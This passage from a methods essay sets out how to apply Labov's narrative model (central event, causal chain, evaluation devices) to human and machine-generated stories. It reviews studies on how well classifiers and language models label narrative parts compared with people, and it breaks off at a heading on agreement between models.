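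Asking readers to name the central event is probably better than asking how eventful the story is, because "very eventful" is a vague standard. Piper and Bagga (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Understanding Narrative Discourse*, had three trained students rate short passages for a range of features. All three gave the same rating on only two of ten passages for eventfulness and two of ten for conflict, compared with eight of ten for dialogue. Ten passages per feature is a small sample.

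Next, each reader asks how the central event happened and writes each step as a sentence with "because". They mark each link as stated, implied or missing, and stop when they reach ordinary behaviour or an initiating event. The word "because" helps exclude actions that merely come earlier. Laidlaw's mother hangs up her coat before she shakes her husband, but that isn't why she shakes him. Labov reduced that story's 26 clauses to the central event and six earlier steps.

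The causal chain in Nora's story is short. Her brother was able to rob the shop because he still had a key. The key explains how he got in but not why he wanted the money, so the reader marks a missing link. *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?* (2025), which tests story plans written by language models, also treats causal soundness and characters' intentions as separate requirements, so a story can meet the first without explaining why its characters act.

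A story can leave out a causal link without being flawed. When Schissel told his brother to stop talking about the rat, his brother's reply made Schissel twist his arm. Schissel never repeats the reply. After decades of thinking about the story, Labov suggested that it amounted to "You're not my father", and most people he asked found this convincing. Listeners can fill the gap because the rest of the story gives them enough information. Readers should therefore note whether they can supply a missing reason from the text or from ordinary knowledge, and what that reason is. Two readers may mark the same link differently if only one knows the mourning customs behind Schissel's order.

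Finally, the readers list the events that follow the central one. They leave out comments and descriptions because Labov's resolution contains only actions. Nora's story ends when her brother opens the door. By analogy with Shambaugh's story, the open door is the resolution, since it reveals a robbery that has already happened.

### Stories that fail the check

In some stories no event stands out because all of them are ordinary:

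> Marta baked six loaves and carried them to the market. She sold four before noon. She talked to the man at the cheese stall about the new road, walked home by the river and counted her coins.

The order is clear, but readers could reasonably choose the sale, the conversation or nothing at all. Raising the stakes everywhere doesn't help:

> Tomas found a letter from his dead wife in the ferry terminal. On the boat he saved a drowning child. That evening his brother, missing for twenty years, knocked on the door, and the village caught fire.

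Any of these events could be the centre of a story, but in this one no event is clearly central and none leads to the next. The readers' second choices are especially useful here because they are likely to vary widely.

Another story may have an obvious central event that comes from nowhere:

> Ines had kept the lighthouse for thirty years. Every evening she polished the lens and wrote the names of the ships in her book. On Tuesday her assistant pushed her down the stairs.

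Any reader would notice the push, but it is the climax and nothing in the text explains it, so it is merely sudden. Adding that Ines had reported the assistant for drinking on duty would supply a cause. The push would also work if it began a longer story that went on to explain it or deal with its effects.

Some events in stories are meant to be inexplicable. Labov analysed a Philadelphia family's story about a man who reads in the *New York Times* that an acquaintance has died, and stops to offer his sympathy to the acquaintance's close friend, George Jensen. Jensen has heard nothing, and they search the newspaper without finding the notice. Just as they finish, someone telephones from New York to say that the man has died. Labov could link most of these events by cause, but he connected the telephone call to the search only with "just when". The coincidence is the point of the story, and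 the people in it find it strange too, whereas Ines's story presents the push as if it needed no explanation.

In other stories, the ending arrives without an event to bring it about:

> Owen had not spoken to his father since the funeral. He drove to the farm and found the kitchen empty. He made tea and looked at the photographs in the hall. By evening he understood that his father had always loved him, and he drove home at peace.

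The last sentence sounds like a resolution, but it has nothing to resolve. A reader who names Owen's change of heart as the central event can't trace it to anything except tea and photographs. If Owen had found a drawer full of unsent letters his father had written to him, his change of heart would have a cause.

Plausibility needs a separate check, because a stated cause can contradict earlier details in the story. If the second paragraph had established that Ines's assistant was blind, for example, recognising her face could not plausibly be his reason for pushing her.

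### An early attempt to automate the search

In 2015, well before chatbots could do such work, Ouyang and McKeown tried to find the most reportable event in a story with a computer. They collected 4,896 stories that people had posted in answer to questions on Reddit. The stories averaged 16 sentences each. In about 470 of them, one person marked the sentences that described or referred to the most reportable event.

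For a separate training set of 4,178 stories, a program estimated where the central event was. It looked for sentences that resembled readers' comments, the original question or the writer's one-line summary, though only 14% of the stories had a summary. On stories that a person had marked, the program's typical error was about five sentences, which is a lot in a 16-sentence story.

The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to recognise the event by changes in the writing. It tracked how features such as sentence length, formality, vividness and emotional tone rose and fell during the story. The researchers counted a block of three sentences as correct if at least one of them was marked.

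| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Choosing the last sentence | 0.146 |
| Choosing at random | 0.281 |
| Measures of change alone, trained on the guessed labels | 0.466 |
| All measures, trained on the guessed labels | 0.519 |
| All measures, starting from hand-marked stories and adding guessed labels that the classifier agreed with | 0.635 |

The best version found 95% of the blocks that contained the central event, but only 48% of the blocks it picked were correct. Many of the wrong ones were vivid, active sentences about something else. This would be a serious weakness with generated fiction, since a model can easily write vivid sentences about minor details.

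Vijayaraghavan and Roy later added estimates of what the narrator wanted and felt at each point. Their program scored 0.694 for the climax and 0.743 for the resolution. These scores can't be compared with those from 2015 because the stories and the way of counting were different. In a separate comparison on one set of stories, removing the estimates lowered the climax score from 0.688 to 0.614. That fits Labov's definition, in which an event is reportable partly because of its effect on people's needs and desires. Neither program was tested on machine-generated stories.

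## Judging whether the story makes its point

A story can have a clear central event, with causes leading up to it, and still leave the reader asking "So what?" Evaluation is the part of Labov's model that is meant to answer that question. Johnstone describes it as the most difficult part to define in structural terms, and reports that several scholars who looked back on the 1967 paper thirty years later thought it the most significant. One of them, the psychologist Jerome Bruner, called Labov and Waletzky's discussion of it "nothing short of breathtaking".

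Evaluation is hard to define because it has no fixed form and can take up a paragraph or a single word. Ulatowska, Olness and colleagues, who study stories told by people with aphasia (a loss of language, often after a stroke), use the linguist Livia Polanyi's definition. She holds that a narrator evaluates something by expressing it in a way that departs from the local norm of the text. On this view, no word is evaluative in itself. For example, a swear word that stands out in a bishop's story may go unnoticed in a sailor's.

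A clause can also have several functions. The psychologist James Deese remarked in the foreword to Peterson and McCabe (1983), *Developmental Psycholinguistics*, that the evaluative functions of clauses are often ambiguous and sometimes contradictory. That may be one reason labellers agree so poorly about evaluation.

### From outside the story inward

The forms of evaluation differ in how far the narrator steps out of the story. *Summary Sheet*, a one-page teaching outline of Labov's scheme from UMass Boston, begins with the form in which the narrator stops the story altogether and moves toward those that stay within it. In the made-up examples below, Nora tells the story of the robbed till herself.

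| What the narrator does | Example |
|---|---|
| Tells the listener the point | What hurt was that he never asked me for it. |
| Tells the listener what she thought at the time | I thought he would at least deny it. |
| Quotes her own thought | I said to myself, "He's going to deny it." |
| Quotes what she said to someone | "You could have asked," I told him. |
| Quotes another person's judgement | The woman next door said, "Your mother would be ashamed of him." |
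| Describes an action that shows what someone was going through | I drove round the block twice before I knocked. |

The outline treats the first two as external evaluation and the rest as embedded. The difference affects how the story feels. Kalmbach (1980), in *The Evaluation of Narrative Retellings by Sixth Grade Students*, cites one of Labov's examples, a secretary's account of a flight from Mexico City that nearly didn't make it. She breaks off to say that "it was the strangest feeling", because nobody could tell whether the plane would get through. If she had quoted herself thinking "this is it!", the listener's attention would have stayed on the flight.

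Evaluative action is the least clearly defined form. The outline contrasts "they were screaming", which focuses on what people were going through, with "they screamed", which reports the next event. This distinction relies heavily on the verb form. It is easier to ask whether the action changes anything that happens later. Driving round the block doesn't affect the robbery, but it shows that Nora dreads what she will find.

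Third-person fiction needs an extra rule because the narrator usually isn't a character. "Nora realised that trust is fragile" reports a thought without quoting it. A tester can count it as external evaluation, by analogy with the outline's second form. This seems right because such a sentence usually states a moral, and generated fiction tends to over-explain its themes.

### Devices inside the clause

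Labov also found evaluation in the grammar of individual clauses. Kalmbach explains that an ordinary narrative clause has only a subject, a past-tense verb and perhaps an object or a few words about how, where or when. When narrators use more complicated grammar, they are often showing that the event matters. Labov sorted these complications into four groups.

| Device | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
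| Intensifier | Strengthens one event, for instance by stress, repetition or a word such as "all" | "fightin' for a lo-o-ong ti-i-me" |
| Comparator | Sets what happened beside something that did not happen, or might have | "he didn't have any money" |
| Correlative | Brings things that happen at the same time into one clause | "working in the garden, nailing pieces of box wood together" |
| Explicative | Adds a subordinate clause that explains or qualifies | "he said no because he hated them both" |

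Comparators include negatives, futures, questions, comparatives and modal verbs such as "could" and "might". Commands are also comparators, because an order suggests that something else will happen if nobody obeys it.

Tense can also signal evaluation. Johnstone describes the linguist Deborah Schiffrin's finding that speakers switch from the past to the present tense ("so he comes up to me") to emphasize a surprising event. A novel written entirely in the present tense has no such switch, so a tester can't use tense to identify evaluation in it.

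A tester who only counts these forms will make mistakes because, as Kalmbach points out, each of them can occur without any evaluative force. "Nora would unlock the door" contains a modal verb, but it describes a habit. The opposite mistake is to look only at what a sentence means. Kalmbach compares "It was not his nature to steal" with "He was an honest person". Both describe the boy's character in nearly the same way, but the first also brings up the theft.

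### Why a story mentions what did not happen

Labov and Waletzky asked why a report of real events should contain clauses about events that didn't happen. Infinitely many things fail to happen in any story, and the narrator mentions only the few that somebody expected, wanted or feared. Labov later stated this as a theorem that narrators evaluate events by comparing them with an alternative reality that never came about.

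The story of the hunter and the tame duck, from the 1967 paper, depends almost entirely on such comparisons. The hunter begins by saying he never beat his dogs. One night a companion shoots at a duck, and the hunter sends his dog, which has never lost a crippled duck on shore, to fetch it. The dog comes back, but "he didn't have the duck". The hunter sends it again, and it stays away longer but still returns with nothing. "I never come nearer shootin' a dog," the hunter says. He sends it a third time, and it doesn't come back, which he says twice. Then he walks over and finds the dog holding one of the hunter's own tame ducks, unharmed, under its paw.

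In the version printed by Labov and Waletzky, a dog runs back and forth and a man goes to look for it. Nobody shoots or beats the dog, and no wild duck is ever found. The missing duck makes the dog seem disobedient, and the near-shooting shows how badly the hunter's mistake might have ended. At the end, he says he would have felt bad if he had ever walloped that dog.

A tester should count a comparator only if the unrealised event was possible at that point and someone in the story had a reason to care about it. This rule is stricter than counting every "not". "She was not angry; she was the sea" contains a negative, but it gives the reader no event to hope for or fear. Labov did not state this rule, but it follows from his view that evaluation concerns human needs and desires.

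*Physicians' messages in problematic sickness certification* (Engblom, Alexanderson and Rudebeck, 2011) looks for Labov's parts in 19 case reports by Swedish doctors, each about a patient whose sick leave had been hard to decide, and finds no comparators. The doctors tried to write neutrally, which may have contributed, but at least part of that result comes from the coding. The researchers class one doctor's sentence, "She could recover if they find suitable work tasks for her," as external evaluation. It is also a comparator by Labov's definition, because it is about something that has not happened.

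The same reports contain evaluation that a list of grammatical forms would miss. One doctor noted that a patient had been on sick leave since 1997 and that the patient had nine dogs and did carpentry. Each fact is neutral, but together they could make a colleague wonder how ill the patient was. Engblom and colleagues call this an extension device. Readers of a generated story should mark such pairings by hand.

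### What changes with age

In 1972 Labov compared how preadolescents, adolescents and adults evaluated their stories, and found that evaluative devices become more common with age. He later summarised the result by writing that the frequency of clauses about unreal events "increases rapidly with age". The preadolescents, his youngest group, provide a useful baseline. In ten stories about fights, averaging 9.6 clauses each, they used 12 intensifiers, 12 comparators, one correlative and one explicative. Labov thought that some of the more complex comparators and correlatives were beyond them.

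Kalmbach compared these figures with his own. He had ten sixth graders in a small Michigan town read one story aloud in the autumn and another in the spring, then tell him or his assistants everything they could remember. In "The Runaway", three boys flee after a scuffle in a shop. In "The Parsley Garden", a boy named Al is caught stealing a hammer, goes back the next day to work for it, and turns down a job. The table shows the counts recalculated per 100 clauses.

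| Device | Labov's fight stories (96 clauses) | Retellings of "The Runaway" (186 clauses) | Retellings of "The Parsley Garden" (280 clauses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensifiers | 12.5 | 14.5 | 11.8 |
| Comparators | 12.5 | 12.4 | 29.6 |
| Correlatives | 1.0 | 10.8 | 6.4 |
| Explicatives | 1.0 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| All four | 27.1 | 43.5 | 55.0 |

The children in the two studies were about the same age, but they came from very different places and had different tasks, so Kalmbach rightly warned against ranking them. Comparing his own two columns is more informative, because the same ten children used more than twice as many comparators when retelling "The Parsley Garden" as when retelling "The Runaway". The few months between the retellings can hardly explain the difference. The printed version of "The Parsley Garden" also has far more comparators than that of "The Runaway" (about 44 per 100 clauses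 against 24), and nearly half of those in the children's retellings are plain negatives. For example, Al has no money, says nothing to the manager and doesn't want the job. The rate of comparators therefore reflects the plot as well as the teller, which is another reason to give people and models the same prompt.

How much storytellers evaluate their stories also depends on the occasion. Wilson compared stories by third and sixth graders and found that both groups evaluated their stories more in a formal style than in an informal one. The older children also used more evaluative grammar.

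Using more devices does not make a story better. Labov noticed that middle-class adults, who had the fullest command of these devices, could lose the point in "an excess of external and syntactic elaboration". A language model was trained on more complex sentences than any adult has read, so it seems more likely to share this fault than the preadolescents' fault.

Kalmbach's study also addresses a weakness in Labov and Waletzky's evidence, in which the pointless stories were the second-hand ones. Peterson and McCabe suspected that Labov had underrated children because he had asked them about television programmes. Kalmbach collected 79 retellings of his two stories and found only three without any evaluation. In one of the others, when the manager talks of taking Al to the police, a boy named Billy adds, "But Al didn't say nuthin". This detail pauses the action, and Kalmbach took it to show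 that Al was ashamed. Billy had not stolen the hammer himself, so a teller can evaluate events without having lived through them, and a model's lack of experience does not excuse a pointless story.

Retelling also makes it easy to compare people with a model, since both start from the same events. In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (*Scientific Reports*, 2024), Fritz Breithaupt and colleagues had people and ChatGPT retell stories in chains of three, with each retelling based on the one before. ChatGPT produced a competent summary at the first step and changed little afterwards. People kept shortening the story, and 55 to 60% of their words and concepts were new at each step. ChatGPT kept more nouns, adjectives and prepositions, while people used more verbs, adverbs and negations.

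Labov's theory would predict the extra negations if people were evaluating more. But the researchers counted kinds of words, not what the words did in the story, and a summary has less room for unreal events than a full retelling. The result also comes from an early ChatGPT, so the gap may no longer exist, but it is a good reason to count comparators in a current model's output.

### Where evaluation gathers

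Labov claimed that evaluation is typically concentrated just before the "most highly evaluated action", which he also called the point of the story. By pausing there, the narrator makes the listener wait for the outcome and shows why it is worth waiting for. A comment after the outcome can still explain it but can no longer create suspense.

As worded, Labov's claim is partly circular, because a reader needs the evaluation to find the most highly evaluated action. According to Johnstone, Polanyi used evaluation in this way as a method, identifying the key events in Americans' stories by looking for the most heavily evaluated narrative clauses. To test Labov's claim, readers have to choose the central event first, by its rarity and effect, and only then check where the evaluation falls.

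Harold Shambaugh's story passes this test. Labov labelled two of its clauses as evaluation. One comes immediately before Shambaugh finds himself on the floor, and the other immediately before the news that his throat is cut. The negatives in the hunter's story also cluster just before he finds his dog. But Labov chose both stories as good examples, and he did not report how often other stories follow the pattern.

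Kalmbach found an evaluation section between the complication and the resolution in all twenty retellings that he analysed closely, but his standard was generous. In a very short retelling from outside those twenty, he took "The cops were after them so they got in a ferry boat" as the evaluation section because it explains why the boys were on the ferry. The quoted sentence also moves the plot along. If an explanation of this kind is enough to count as evaluation, few stories with a middle could fail the test.

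### Stating a feeling or reporting an event

In 1997, Labov made the bolder claim that objective reporting moves listeners more than statements of feeling do. He called an event objective if the narrator learned of it through the senses, and subjective if it came from memory, emotion or an inner sensation. Shambaugh's story is objective throughout. He reports what people said and did, and a bystander delivers the worst news. When Labov retold the story, about a third of any audience drew a sharp breath at the last line.

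Labov had also noticed that university-educated speakers tended to report their emotions, while many working-class speakers hardly mentioned them, even when describing a death. He thought the restrained stories gripped people most, and proposed that objectivity is necessary for passing an experience on to a listener. Some writers on therapy instead regard that restraint as a sign that something is wrong.

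Labov admitted that "no hard data supports" his claim, although he mentioned some experimental evidence that objective reports are more believable. His own evidence was how audiences reacted to stories he picked and performed. Those stories differ in subject as well as style, and an audience would probably gasp at a cut throat even if the narrator said he was terrified. The woman whose car left the road in the snow says she thought "OH MY GOD". That is a subjective report by Labov's definition, but it doesn't obviously harm her story, so "necessary" seems too strong.

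Peterson and McCabe's findings are consistent with Labov's observation about restraint. The children they studied usually expressed emotion in their stories, but their accounts of death were almost purely descriptive. This shows how some children tell serious stories, but not how listeners respond to them. A fairly easy way to test that directly would be to write two versions of the same story that differ only in whether the narrator names the feeling, and give each to a different group of readers. Until such results exist, a tester shouldn't mark down a generated story simply because a character says that she is afraid.

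### Three checks on four versions of a story

Labov's claims suggest three things to measure. They are a proposal, with no established pass marks.

The first measure is the number of comparators divided by the number of narrative clauses. The second is external evaluation as a share of the clauses that contain evaluation. The third is the share of evaluated clauses that fall within the three clauses before the central event. The tester compares this with those three clauses' share of the whole text.

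The four passages below are made up, and all describe the same mistake in a chemist's shop. In the first, the telling gives the mistake no point:

> Lena gave Mr Aziz a bag of tablets, and he got on the bus. She picked up the next bag and saw his name on it. She went out to the bus and swapped the bags. She walked back to the shop and served a woman with a cough.

A reader can guess that the wrong tablets might be dangerous, but the passage gives the swap no more weight than the cough. The second version keeps the first three sentences and replaces the last with a moral:

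> As she walked back, she realised that small mistakes can have serious consequences, and that caring for people means paying attention.

This tells the reader what to think, but it could follow almost any story about a mistake. It also arrives when the danger is over. In the third version, the writer decorates everything:

> Lena handed a white bag across the counter, and Mr Aziz got on the bus. She picked up the next bag and saw his name on it. She ran out to the bus and swapped the bags with trembling hands. Then she went back to the shop and served a woman with a cough.

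If evaluation is a departure from the local norm, there is hardly any here, because decoration is the norm. The trembling hands might have stood out in the first version. The last version uses plainer language and mentions several things that did not happen:

> Lena gave Mr Aziz a bag of tablets, and he got on the bus. She picked up the next bag and saw his name on it. He never waited until he was home to take the first one. She didn't stop for her coat, and she didn't lock the till. She got to him as he was taking the cap off. She swapped the bags. "I'd have had two," he said.

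In the table, "central event" means the moment when Lena stops him, which is the swap in the first three versions and her arrival in the fourth.

| Version | Comparators per narrative clause | External share | Evaluation in the three clauses before the central event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare events | 0 | No evaluation | No evaluation |
| Stated moral | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Even decoration | 0 | 0% | 38%, in 38% of the text |
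| Things that did not happen | 0.57 | 0% | 75%, in 30% of the text |

These figures use the strict rule for comparators. *Summary Sheet* also lists similes as comparators, and if they were counted, the decorated version would score 0.50, almost as high as the last version. But "like a startled bird" compares Lena with a bird, and the reader learns nothing about what might have happened to Mr Aziz. The "can" in the moral would also earn a point if a program searched only for modal verbs. A tester should therefore record similes and general truths separately.

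The external share is also easy to misread. Kalmbach found only one clear case of external evaluation in his twenty retellings, when a girl named Betty stopped to explain that one of the boys was "kind of scared and everything". He attributed its rarity to the children's inexperience as storytellers and considered Betty one of the more skilled. So a low share doesn't prove that a writer is subtle. A narrator who steps in once, at the right moment, may be showing considerable skill.

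Before anyone counts, two readers should separately write the point of the story in one sentence and mark the clauses that led them to it. For the last version, they might write that Lena's mistake nearly poisoned a man who trusted her, and mark the cap and "I'd have had two". If they can mark only the closing moral, the events don't convey the point on their own. If they mark every clause, or their sentences have nothing in common, the story has probably emphasised so much that nothing stands out.

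## Having a language model do the labelling

Two readers who separately label 100 stories of 20 clauses each make 4,000 decisions, and counting comparators is additional work. A language model can label the same clauses in minutes. But nobody seems to have published a test of how well a model's labels match people's on all six of Labov's parts, so a tester has to rely on studies that used fewer labels or a different scheme.

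### Programs trained on labelled clauses

Before chatbots, researchers trained classifiers on clauses that people had labelled. Swanson and colleagues used 40 of their 50 blog stories for training and the other ten for testing. Their program used clues such as negation and the clause's position in the story, and the most useful was a main verb in the past tense. Its F1 score was 0.69 overall, with 0.78 for evaluation, 0.69 for action and 0.57 for orientation. It scored 0.77 on clauses to which all three labellers had given the same label and 0.58 on those where only two had agreed.

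*Exploring aspects of similarity between spoken personal narratives* used a small neural network, which scored 0.85 on career stories when tested only on clauses on which all three workers had agreed, about a third of the total. The score fell to 0.68 when the test included clauses on which two of the three had agreed. On Swanson and colleagues' blog stories, the network scored 0.63, compared with 0.50 for calling every clause evaluation. A simpler program trained on the blogs scored only 0.37 on the career stories, worse than calling every clause evaluation. So a classifier that works on one kind of story may fail on another, and neither group trained theirs on generated fiction.

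A large language model doesn't need this training, because the tester can put the definitions in the prompt. In an early example, *CLAUSE-ATLAS*, Troiano and Vossen (2024) used one of the first ChatGPT models to label 41,715 clauses from nineteenth- and twentieth-century English novels. Their three labels were events, subjective experience and context, which roughly match complicating action, evaluation and orientation. The labels leave out the parts people find hardest to agree on, such as the coda.

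### Four models and a story about a dog

*LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison with people. Speakers told stories from sets of six pictures. In one set, a dog chases a mouse and bumps into a tree, a boy climbs the tree to get his balloon back, and the dog steals the boy's sausages.

The researchers used a story grammar, which divides a story according to what the characters want and do. Each of the three episodes has an initiating event, a goal, an attempt, an outcome and a reaction. With the time and place, that makes 17 elements. The scheme has no abstract or coda, and only the reactions come close to Labov's evaluation.

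Two trained people and four language models separately judged which elements appeared in each of 64 stories. Two of the models came from DeepSeek and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. The fourth, a smaller Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's output, can run on researchers' own machines. The table shows agreement as kappa, and each model's figure is the average of its agreement with each of the two people.

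| | Two people | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All elements | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Time | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Outcome | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Place | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Reaction | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Goal | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Initiating event | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
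| Attempt | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Children's stories | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Older adults' stories | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Young adults' stories | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

DeepSeek-R1, the best model overall, came fairly close to the level of agreement between the two people, but scores varied widely between elements. DeepSeek-R1 was the worst model at recognising places, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.97 for time but only 0.45 for attempt.

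Many of the mistakes came from matching words without regard to the grammar around them. When a child said that the boy wanted to reach for the balloon, Qwen3 marked an attempt as well as a goal. When the same child mentioned that the boy was carrying sausages, Qwen3 and the small model marked the dog noticing them, which had not happened yet. Mistakes like the first would be serious in a Labovian analysis, which depends on separating what happened from what somebody only wanted to happen.

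The models did worst on the young adults' stories, even though the two people agreed most on these. Zhao and colleagues think this is because young adults used more varied words and put several elements into one sentence, as when the dog "happily ate its sausage". Fiction writers often do both. But the finding rests on only three young adults, who told two stories each.

The researchers then had DeepSeek-R1 label all 414 stories in their collection, which took about three hours, and people spent about 21 hours checking the labels. The researchers estimated that labelling everything by hand would have taken 69 hours, so the total time fell by 65%. They do not report comparing the checked labels with labels people made from scratch, so some of the time saved may come from people accepting suggestions they would not have thought of themselves.

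### Why a rating can be easier than a label

Other studies have had models rate a whole text for some quality, with mixed results. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) surveys 68 studies that combined language models with theories of narrative. It describes the correlations between models' and people's annotations as "typically low to moderate" and concludes that models cannot always replace experts.

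The same three researchers, working with Andrew Piper, got much better results later that year. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured narrativity, the degree to which a text is like a narrative. They averaged three ratings from 1 to 5, for how prominent the characters are, how clearly the events follow one another and how vividly the text creates a world. They compared two models' ratings with people's on 394 short passages. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the texts in exactly the same order, was at least 0.83.

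Three of the researchers also compared 90 pairs of generated stories and chose the more narrative one in each. The models gave a higher score to the majority's choice in 96% and 97% of pairs.

Both tasks were fairly easy. The passages came from 18 genres, and almost anyone can tell that a memoir is more like a story than an academic article. For each of the 90 pairs, the researchers had disabled parts of the model linked to narrativity before it wrote one story, and the same number of random parts before it wrote the other. A tester comparing two competent short stories has to make much finer distinctions.

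Ratings also have an advantage over clause labels when agreement is measured, because near misses can count as partial agreement. A rater who gives a story 4 when everyone else gives it 5 is nearly right, whereas labelling a clause as coda when it is resolution is wrong. For the researchers' choices between the stories in the 90 pairs, alpha was 0.64 when all disagreements counted equally, but 0.81 when a disagreement between one story and a tie counted as smaller than a disagreement between the two stories.

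A correlation also ignores constant errors. If a model scores every story exactly one point higher than people do, its scores still correlate perfectly with theirs. Agreement on the labels, however, falls if the model finds one extra evaluation clause in every story. One mistake about a clause can also cause others. A model that picks the wrong central event will put the boundary between complicating action and resolution in the wrong place, and may mislabel every event between the right central event and the one it picked.

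Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of task in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*. Three language models rated three-sentence passages for qualities such as conflict and sensory detail, and judged the order and causes of pairs of events. For the ratings, the models' average agreement with people was an alpha of 0.71, about the same as people's agreement with one another (0.75 for qualities of the characters and 0.69 for the setting). For the pairs of events, the models' average agreement with people was a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.68 between people. Because alpha and kappa are different measures, it is safer to compare models with people on each task than to compare the two tasks directly.

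Broad ratings are not always easy for language models, however. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) had four older models rate 1,056 stories for six qualities, including surprise and empathy. The models' ratings matched people's only weakly to moderately on individual stories, but very well when averaged across all the stories by each storytelling system. A model may therefore rank two systems correctly even if its score for any one story is unreliable.

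### Counting Todorov's stages

A tester can also have a model look for the stages that a theory predicts and turn what it finds into a score. Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) did this in *Retell, Reward, Repeat* with a theory by the literary scholar Tzvetan Todorov, who described a story as moving from one stable situation to another in five stages: equilibrium, disruption, recognition of the disruption, an attempt to deal with it, and a new equilibrium.

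Annotators tag the stages and count how many different ones they have found. If *s* is that number, then

narrativity = the smaller of *s* + 1 and 5

A text without a disruption scores 1, whatever else it contains. A story can get full marks with only four stages, because the researchers didn't want to penalise one that starts in the middle of the action or ends on a cliffhanger. The story about Nora's shop starts with the till drawer already on the floor and stops when her brother opens the door. A reader might find a disruption, a recognition and an attempt, which would give it a score of 4.

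The researchers tested the measure on 200 short stories whose endings people or models had rewritten to fit a changed event. Three people, who didn't know which endings came from models, tagged the stages. On average, each person's scores correlated at 0.48 with the median of the other two. The best of three models, Gemini-3-Flash, reached 0.50 with the median of all three people's scores, while the other two models reached 0.39 and 0.32. Gemini agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, which was only moderately.

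The annotators agreed even less about whether a story was logical, with an average correlation of 0.24. In one story, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money and looks around for something else he can afford. One annotator thought this was impossible because he had no money. Another assumed he had forgotten only the large sum for the bicycle and still had his usual cash. Better models would not settle this disagreement, because it comes from the annotators' different assumptions about the story.

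The measure is easy to check, because anyone can ask which sentence counted as the disruption. But it leaves out evaluation. Labov and Waletzky's pointless story about the pig has a disruption (somebody throws the pig out into the rain), an attempt (the pig takes a boat) and a new equilibrium (a fisherman brings it to shore). The story would probably score 4 out of 5.

### A procedure for Labov's parts

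The tester should decide where each clause begins and ends before asking the model for labels. People can split the text themselves or correct a program's split, then number the clauses. The model returns one label for each numbered clause. If the model splits the text itself, the tester can't tell whether a disagreement is about where a clause ends or what it does.

The prompt should define each label and say what doesn't count. Zhao and colleagues relied mainly on positive examples and suggest adding negative ones, such as a sentence that expresses a wish and looks like an attempt. It should also set an order for the decisions, much as Li and colleagues did for people:

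1. Find the clauses that report or reveal the most reportable event, or answer that no event stands out.
2. Find the other events. Those before the most reportable event are complicating action, and those after it are resolution.
3. Decide whether each remaining clause is abstract, orientation, evaluation, coda or none of these.
4. Go back through all the clauses and mark any that also carry evaluation.

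If no event stands out, the model should label every event as complicating action. Longer instructions may not help, since Chhun and colleagues found that detailed guidelines did not reliably improve their models' ratings. It is worth trying a few versions of the instructions on practice stories.

The model needs the whole story each time, even if the tester asks about only one clause. Watahiki and colleagues describe Labovian analysis as moving back and forth between the parts of a text and the whole, which a model can't do if it is given only one clause at a time. Each story should have a new conversation, so that the labels for one story don't influence the labels for the next.

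Human and generated stories should look alike when the model receives them. The tester can remove authors' names, remarks to the user and differences in formatting. This removes the most obvious clues to which stories were generated, though it won't hide their style.

It is best to use at least two models from different developers, and to avoid the ones that wrote the stories. A model that helped choose or revise the stories shouldn't score them either. In the Todorov study, Liu and colleagues used some models to give feedback during training and kept Gemini for the final scoring. If the same model had done both, training might have raised the scores without improving the stories.

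Two people then label a sample of the stories without seeing the models' answers. The sample should include human and generated stories. The tester should use half of it to improve the prompt and the other half to measure agreement. Johnson and colleagues did something similar with their ratings. They used half of about 400 hand-labelled passages to check the language models and the other half to check a smaller program trained on the models' labels.

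The sample may need to be large because some labels are rare. Twenty stories of twenty clauses contain 400 clauses, but only about 20 will be codas if codas are as rare as in the Japanese interviews. For each label, the tester should report how often the model agrees with the people and how often the two people agree with each other, since their agreement sets a practical ceiling for the model.

### Finding parts that aren't there

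A model asked to look for six parts may find all six because the prompt mentions them. The Mandarin study provides some evidence of this. Zhao and colleagues print one child's story with the labels from two people and from each model. Both people found the same 11 of the 17 elements, while DeepSeek-R1 found 12, the small model 14, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 15 each. Neither person found an attempt in any episode, but every model found at least one.

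In the prompt, the researchers had told the models that an element could be missing. But they had also included a summary of the picture story with an attempt in each episode, which may have led the models to label elements that the child hadn't expressed. This is only one of the 64 stories, and the researchers don't report how often the models added elements across the whole set.

Models can also miss stories. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a study in which GPT-4 was less likely than crowd workers to recognise a story in texts about habits and other abstract actions.

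A tester can measure both errors with texts that people have already checked. The passage about the smells and noises in Nora's shop contains no events, and the one about Marta's six loaves has no clear central event. A tester can also delete the coda from a human story and see whether the model still labels part of it as a coda. If it often does, a high count of codas in generated stories is very weak evidence that those stories have them.

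### Favouring familiar writing

A model might also find more evaluation, or a clearer point, in writing that resembles its own. When Chhun and colleagues used language models to rate stories, those by newer models scored at least as well as those by people. Most of the models they had tested as raters were related to the models that wrote the stories. The researchers suggest that the newer models may have scored well because their stories resembled their training text. A rater trained on similar text could favour such stories. But the high scores don't prove bias, because the stories may simply have been good.

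No study seems to have tested whether a model applies Labov's labels more generously to its own stories. A tester could have each model label stories by people, by itself and by other models, then compare its labels with people's. A model that labels two more clauses per story as evaluation than people do, but only in its own stories, is favouring them.

### Agreement between models

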